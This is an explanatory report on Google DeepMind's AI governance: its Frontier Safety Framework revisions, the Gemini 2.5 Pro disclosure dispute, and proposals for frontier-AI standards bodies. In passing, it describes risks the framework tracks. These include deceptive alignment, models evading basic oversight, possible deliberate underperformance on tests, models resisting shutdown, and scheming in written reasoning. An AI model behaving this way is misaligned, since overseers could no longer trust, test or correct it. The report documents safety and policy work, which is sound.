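Dafoe founded and directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford before he moved to DeepMind. At DeepMind, he led long-term strategy and governance, and later frontier safety and governance. GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as senior director of frontier strategy and governance. Some career-data sites call him vice-president of AI policy, but his biographies do not support that title, which wrongly suggests that he runs DeepMind's relations with governments.

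Dafoe's team does work that is closer to research. An OECD biography describes Lewis Ho as a researcher on Google DeepMind's "AGI Strategy and Governance" team who studies how to govern frontier AI, especially through institutions. That team is probably Dafoe's under another name.

Several other groups work in this field. AGI safety and alignment researchers study how to keep advanced models under human control, security staff protect model weights from theft, and William Isaac heads ethics research. No single executive seems to be responsible for the Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan, but not Dafoe, signed *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's third version.

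### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains five critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

| Critical capability level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
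| Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | Level 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates (judged from actual use) | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

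The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with measures such as background checks and a 24-hour response team to protect against insiders and well-resourced outside groups.

For the cyber level, for example, staff first describe how an attacker might use a model. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, they run "early warning evaluations" based on those scenarios. They give the model tools and extra computing power, because an attacker would probably do the same. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, since a later version could reach that level before the next full round of tests.

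When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, according to Google's technical report. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

If a model reaches the critical level, it needs stronger security for its weights and stronger safeguards against misuse. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, closing accounts and checking users' identities. Testers then try to get past the safeguards. Staff also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An external release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, and staff must submit any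 major change to the safety case for another review.

The process leaves a lot to judgement. After an alert, staff can adjust the alert threshold if they think the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. They can also consider whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's model may add little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

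Informing governments is also partly optional, because Google DeepMind says it "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

### The revisions from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, and planned to fully implement it by early 2025. The framework set critical capability levels in four areas, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

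Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework followed on February 4, 2025, the same day Google removed the list of banned uses from its AI Principles. According to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the new version also covered deceptive alignment, the danger that a model appears to obey while it pursues other goals. It named committees that could approve a response plan, including the Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg.

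Version 3.0, from September 22, 2025, introduced the harmful manipulation level. A Google DeepMind representative said that tests for it included studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Flynn and colleagues also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Otherwise, a company could use such a model on its own research for months without a review.

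Version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the second covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that staff cannot rule out serious damage to human control. Google DeepMind also raised the recommended security for the three misuse levels from 2 to 2+.

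Version 3.1 is vaguer than version 2.0 about who decides, though. Its governance section is one paragraph long and names no committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a GovAI staff member, welcomed the earlier thresholds and stronger security but called the governance section "thin", noting that it does not establish who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

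The same author wanted to replace the framework's "as needed" with firm rules on when outside experts take part, and noted that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Dafoe founded GovAI, so this criticism comes from a fairly friendly source, which makes it more convincing.

### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, South Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit in Seoul as a follow-up to the one at Bletchley Park. Lue (2024) set out Google DeepMind's hopes for the summit in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, published three days after the laboratory's framework. Google was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

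The signatories promised to assess severe risks before they deployed a frontier model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they did this, including any role for governments and other outsiders, except for sensitive information. They set no deadline for publishing a model's test results.

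Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The company said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The first card, published in mid-April, was six pages long and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The result on the cyber alert threshold came out later, after people had been using the model for some time.

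The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, so labeling it experimental did not make it harder to misuse. This weakened Google's case for treating an experimental release differently. In a report to the OECD dated April 22, Google (2025) described gradual deployment as a critical way to reduce risk, in which staff test a model first, then trusted outsiders, then a small share of users.

At the end of August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories warned that the release of Gemini 2.5 set a dangerous precedent. They asked Google to treat any public release as deployment, commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose which outsiders had tested its models and when. Google replied that it was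 fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

The complaint was largely about when Google told the public, while Google's reply mostly addressed whether it had tested the model. The commitments did not strictly require a model card on the day of release, so calling this a clear breach goes too far. But the parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the commitments, because outsiders cannot judge whether a company assessed the risks properly before release if they see the evidence only weeks afterwards.

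Google has since published more information, and sooner. According to Google in February 2026, it released a report on the framework tests with the launch of Gemini 3, gave the AI Security Institute early access, and named three of its independent evaluators, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

On September 30, 2026, Google went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On October 13, Dragan and Popa described the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, covers tests against critical and tracked levels, independent outside testing, and the possibility that the model recognised a test and deliberately did badly. Under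 version 3.1 of the framework, staff may skip the full assessment for a small, low-risk external release if the governance function accepts the risk, so a restricted release before the safety report does not in itself breach the framework.

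## What DeepMind's policy leaders have argued about regulation

In July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis published the most detailed plan for regulation yet by any DeepMind leader. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to create a standards body to test the most powerful AI models before release. He signed the essay with his job title, but it was a personal statement. Google had published its own, more cautious plan in June.

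### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wrote that AGI is probably only a few years away, that frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity, and that biological and nuclear risks may soon follow. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems if they have enough time. But companies and countries are racing each other, and the models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He concluded that an outside body should test frontier models and be able to slow development if the danger grows.

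He wants to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding. It would need a lot of computing power and would compete with those companies for staff. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, put the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Thomas had proposed such a body in April, before Google or Hassabis did.

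The standards body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer let people download it. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish model cards, vet key staff and pay for safety research. All other models would be exempt, which is meant to spare startups and universities.

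Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron, which scores above the thresholds, on June 30. In the first, voluntary phase, the developer can hand Heron over to the body from the start of June. The body's staff, with help from federal agencies and the US national laboratories, test whether Heron can assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for deception and attempts to get around its safeguards. If they find Heron can break into hospital networks, they can urge the developer to fix the problem, but the developer can still release Heron on June 30.

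In the later, compulsory phase, the developer could not release Heron in the United States until it passed. If someone found a critical weakness in August, the developer would have to work on it with the standards body. Heron Mini, a smaller model that scored below the thresholds, would be exempt from the whole process.

Hassabis proposed review "up to 30 days before release", which sets a maximum but no minimum, so the developer could submit Heron on June 29. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. Only a planned release would trigger the review, but the self-improving AI systems that Hassabis himself warned about could do damage inside the company that built them before anyone planned to sell them. Thomas would test models for internal use as well.

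The power to slow development is the boldest and least detailed part of the plan. Hassabis wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary", but did not explain who would decide, on what evidence, or what would happen to a company that refused. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, so Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety.

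### Support, and the problem of who pays

Many of Hassabis's rivals liked the idea. According to Kahn, Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. The plan would require little of them at first, so their praise is weak evidence that they would accept the compulsory phase.

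Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary review, but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, would skip the voluntary phase. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model from the first day.

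The most serious objection is that an industry can capture a regulator it pays for. In AI, the regulator would also depend on the companies for access to models and for much of its expertise, so it may avoid findings that would cost them a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities.

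FINRA's record supports this worry. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms on securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

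Hassabis offered a partial answer when he told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the watchdog's board and that the watchdog should develop its own secret tests (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). FINRA already has such a majority, with 12 public governors to 10 from the industry, so an independent majority is probably not enough.

Thomas would add a supervising agency that could write a rule itself if the body failed to, and punish the body for lax enforcement. He would also fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw its share. The Council on Foreign Relations experts would go further and allow only money from outside the industry to fund defining "safe". Both proposals are improvements, but Thomas's depends on a government willing to supervise.

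### From a federal body to an industry one

Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for a body under the SEC. The White House then prepared an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

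The three companies then went ahead without government oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for outside testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. In late September its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Its enforcement powers were also undefined, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

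This version keeps the industry funding but drops the federal supervisor, which was the main protection against capture. It also strengthens a complaint about competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The exemption for weaker models partly answers this complaint, since most small companies would face no tests, but the founders would still write the rules that a growing rival had to meet.

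### Lue and Larter on international standards

Tom Lue, speaking for the company ahead of the Seoul summit two years earlier, had also argued for common standards, but he wanted them to be international from the start. He reasoned that many frontier risks cross borders, that the science of testing for them was young, and that national testing regimes could duplicate or contradict one another. He therefore wanted governments to use the summits to agree on shared benchmarks and methods. He also called for a permanent scientific report on AI safety, loosely modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

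A single set of rules is also cheaper for a company that sells everywhere, and the rules may be weak if every government has to agree to them. Separate regimes have an advantage that Lue did not discuss, since one country's testers may catch problems that another's miss. But the American and British safety institutes had already agreed to develop a common approach to testing, which supports Lue's case by showing that countries could start cooperating before every government agreed.

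In 2026 Hassabis reversed the order, proposing that the United States build its system first, after which other countries might join a shared one. This is faster, but the Council on Foreign Relations experts doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan will readily accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

Owen Larter's job involves persuading those governments. In the June 2026 interview, which he gave in his official role, he and Frazier discussed more than the usual contest between the United States, the EU and China. They also covered coordination after a recent US-China summit and the role of the Frontier Model Forum. A company can join the Forum, or sign a national partnership, without waiting for a treaty, but such arrangements are mostly voluntary, so they cannot stop a release.

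### Lundblad and Dafoe on what regulation can change

As Google DeepMind's director of public policy, Nicklas Lundblad told Hannah Fry, host of the company's podcast, that regulation should focus on reducing harm. He argued that the risks and rewards of a new technology are hard to judge in advance and depend on how people use it, so lawmakers should follow the evidence and be ready to revise their rules.

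This works well for a case like a biased hiring tool, where investigators can measure the harm and a court can remedy much of it. It works less well when AI helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence might be a disaster. Testing before release partly solves this problem by producing evidence earlier, which is how Hassabis's standards body fits with Lundblad's approach.

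Allan Dafoe, then Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin (*Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*) that technology gives societies new options and that military and economic competition pushes them to take those options. He cited Japan, which had limited its own technology for centuries until American steam warships forced it to open to trade in 1853. Within 15 years it was rapidly modernising.

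Dafoe's second premise was that such a system often resists attempts to change its course, so much effort can achieve very little. But people still have some influence over who develops a technology and what they use it for first. He concluded that people should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. For him, that includes better tests for dangerous abilities, AI systems that are good at cooperating, and international governance, because individual companies' policies will not be enough.

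Dafoe himself raised the objection that talk of inevitable AGI "deprives citizens of agency". He replied that giving people a naive idea of what they can change doesn't help them. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to stop all AI research by protest alone. It is less convincing from an employee of a leading competitor, because Google's own decisions are part of the pressure he describes. If the three largest laboratories agreed to slow down, the competitive structure would change.

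Falling training costs also pose a problem for Hassabis's thresholds. In the interview, Dafoe cited an estimate that training a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper every two years, so a $100 million model would cost $1 million after four. He hoped that responsible developers would stay ahead and use their better models for defence, but doubted that this would work for biological weapons, where attack is much easier than protection. If the standards body raises its thresholds as the best models improve, a cheap model could become exempt while it is still dangerous. The body would therefore also need a fixed limit for dangerous abilities.

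### Krier, the newsletter and the DeepMind Institute

Séb Krier leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*. He is a lawyer and former head of regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, where he led a review of AI in the public sector. MATS's *Sebastien Krier (Seb)* describes his work as using research to shape the company's policies on frontier AI, though his own essays are more speculative than that suggests.

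Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, published with the Cosmos Institute in September 2025, builds on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. People could settle many disputes, such as those over noise from a building site, by bargaining, but finding everyone affected and negotiating with them costs too much. Krier argued that personal AI agents could make these costs low, so societies would need fewer uniform rules set centrally. The state would still define people's rights, enforce agreements and deal with catastrophic risks. One difficulty is that richer people could afford to pay for quiet, or for noise, and might also have better agents.

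In the December 2025 paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Krier, Nenad Tomašev and three Google DeepMind colleagues argued that AGI might first appear as a network of agents with different skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. They proposed that such agents should trade and cooperate inside controlled markets, with records that auditors can check. If they are right, testing one model at a time, as the body Hassabis proposed would do, could miss abilities that emerge only when many models work together.

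Krier's colleagues also publish in AI Policy Perspectives, a newsletter by Google DeepMind staff with essays, interviews and research summaries. In November 2024, Conor Griffin and four colleagues published a long essay there on how governments could speed up the use of AI in science. Staff sign their own pieces, so the newsletter is a good guide to what the policy staff are thinking about, but not to what Google would support in a legislature.

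The DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026, also formally separates its contributors' views from Google's. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) names its directors as Shane Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The institute publishes essays on AGI by people inside and outside the company. It states that these essays "should not be read as Google's official view", and it has reprinted Hassabis's July essay under that disclaimer.

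Some of the other essays deal directly with regulation. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable so people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Hassabis wanted his standards body to check for the same thing. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for the economic disruption that AGI might cause. The disclaimer lets staff discuss such ideas openly without committing Google to act on any of them.

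### Harding's case for democratic control

Verity Harding wrote *AI Needs You* (2024) after leaving DeepMind, and she gives the public a much larger role than her former colleagues do. She argues that politics shaped three earlier technologies and that citizens can shape AI too. During the Cold War, rival governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock worked out a compromise on IVF and embryo research, including a 14-day limit on keeping embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The internet is a more mixed example, with successful shared management of its address system but also commercial excess and, after the September 11 attacks, mass surveillance.

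The comparison is limited because private companies own the leading AI models and can move their work abroad, whereas governments ran the space programmes and British embryo researchers needed a licence. Harding's history shows that a field can flourish under strict rules, as IVF did in Britain. But it leaves open whether governments can impose such rules when the main developers are this rich and competing this hard.

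Hassabis partly agrees with her. He wrote that technologists alone should not settle what people will value or how they will live after AGI. But he would fill most of the seats on his standards body with technical experts, and he reserved none for the general public. The members of Warnock's committee, by contrast, had to decide what society would accept as well as what was safe.

### Google's formal positions

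Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which Kent Walker's government affairs organisation presented on June 25, sets out the company's official plan for the United States. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency that could veto its decisions. Who has to join would at first depend on a model's training computation, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Google would replace this with a test of dangerous abilities as soon as possible.

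| | Hassabis's essay | Google's paper | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check before release | Tests by the body, voluntary and later compulsory | The developer's own statement that it followed its safety framework | Standards for outside testing; its own role undecided |
| Regular audits | Outside auditors to help with tests | Yearly, of procedures first and models later | Certification of auditors |
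| Coordinated slowdown | Possible | Not proposed | Not announced |

Google's plan is easier on developers in the short term. An auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its models were safe. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, and the report would stay confidential. Walker (2026) described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

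For everyday uses of AI, Google would mostly adapt existing laws to deal with specific harms, much as Lundblad recommended. In Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gregory Gondwe objects that the company is thereby helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The line between everyday uses and frontier AI matters because Google would give only the frontier category a new regulator, and that category would not include jobs, privacy or children's safety.

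Google has accepted more regulation in Europe than it wanted. Walker announced in July 2025 that the company would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to assess severe risks before they put a model on the market and to report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties resemble what Hassabis and Lue have asked for, except that a public authority receives the reports. Walker warned that the Act and the code could still slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

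California legislators passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors every year. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a minimum training cost. Google asked for substantial amendments. Two years later, it proposed yearly audits and the same threshold, but under a federal body and without the bill's provisions for public versions of audit reports and lawsuits by the state's attorney general. Google also says it has supported other state laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports. It now accepts many of the duties in the California bill, and its remaining differences are mainly about who enforces them and how much is made public.
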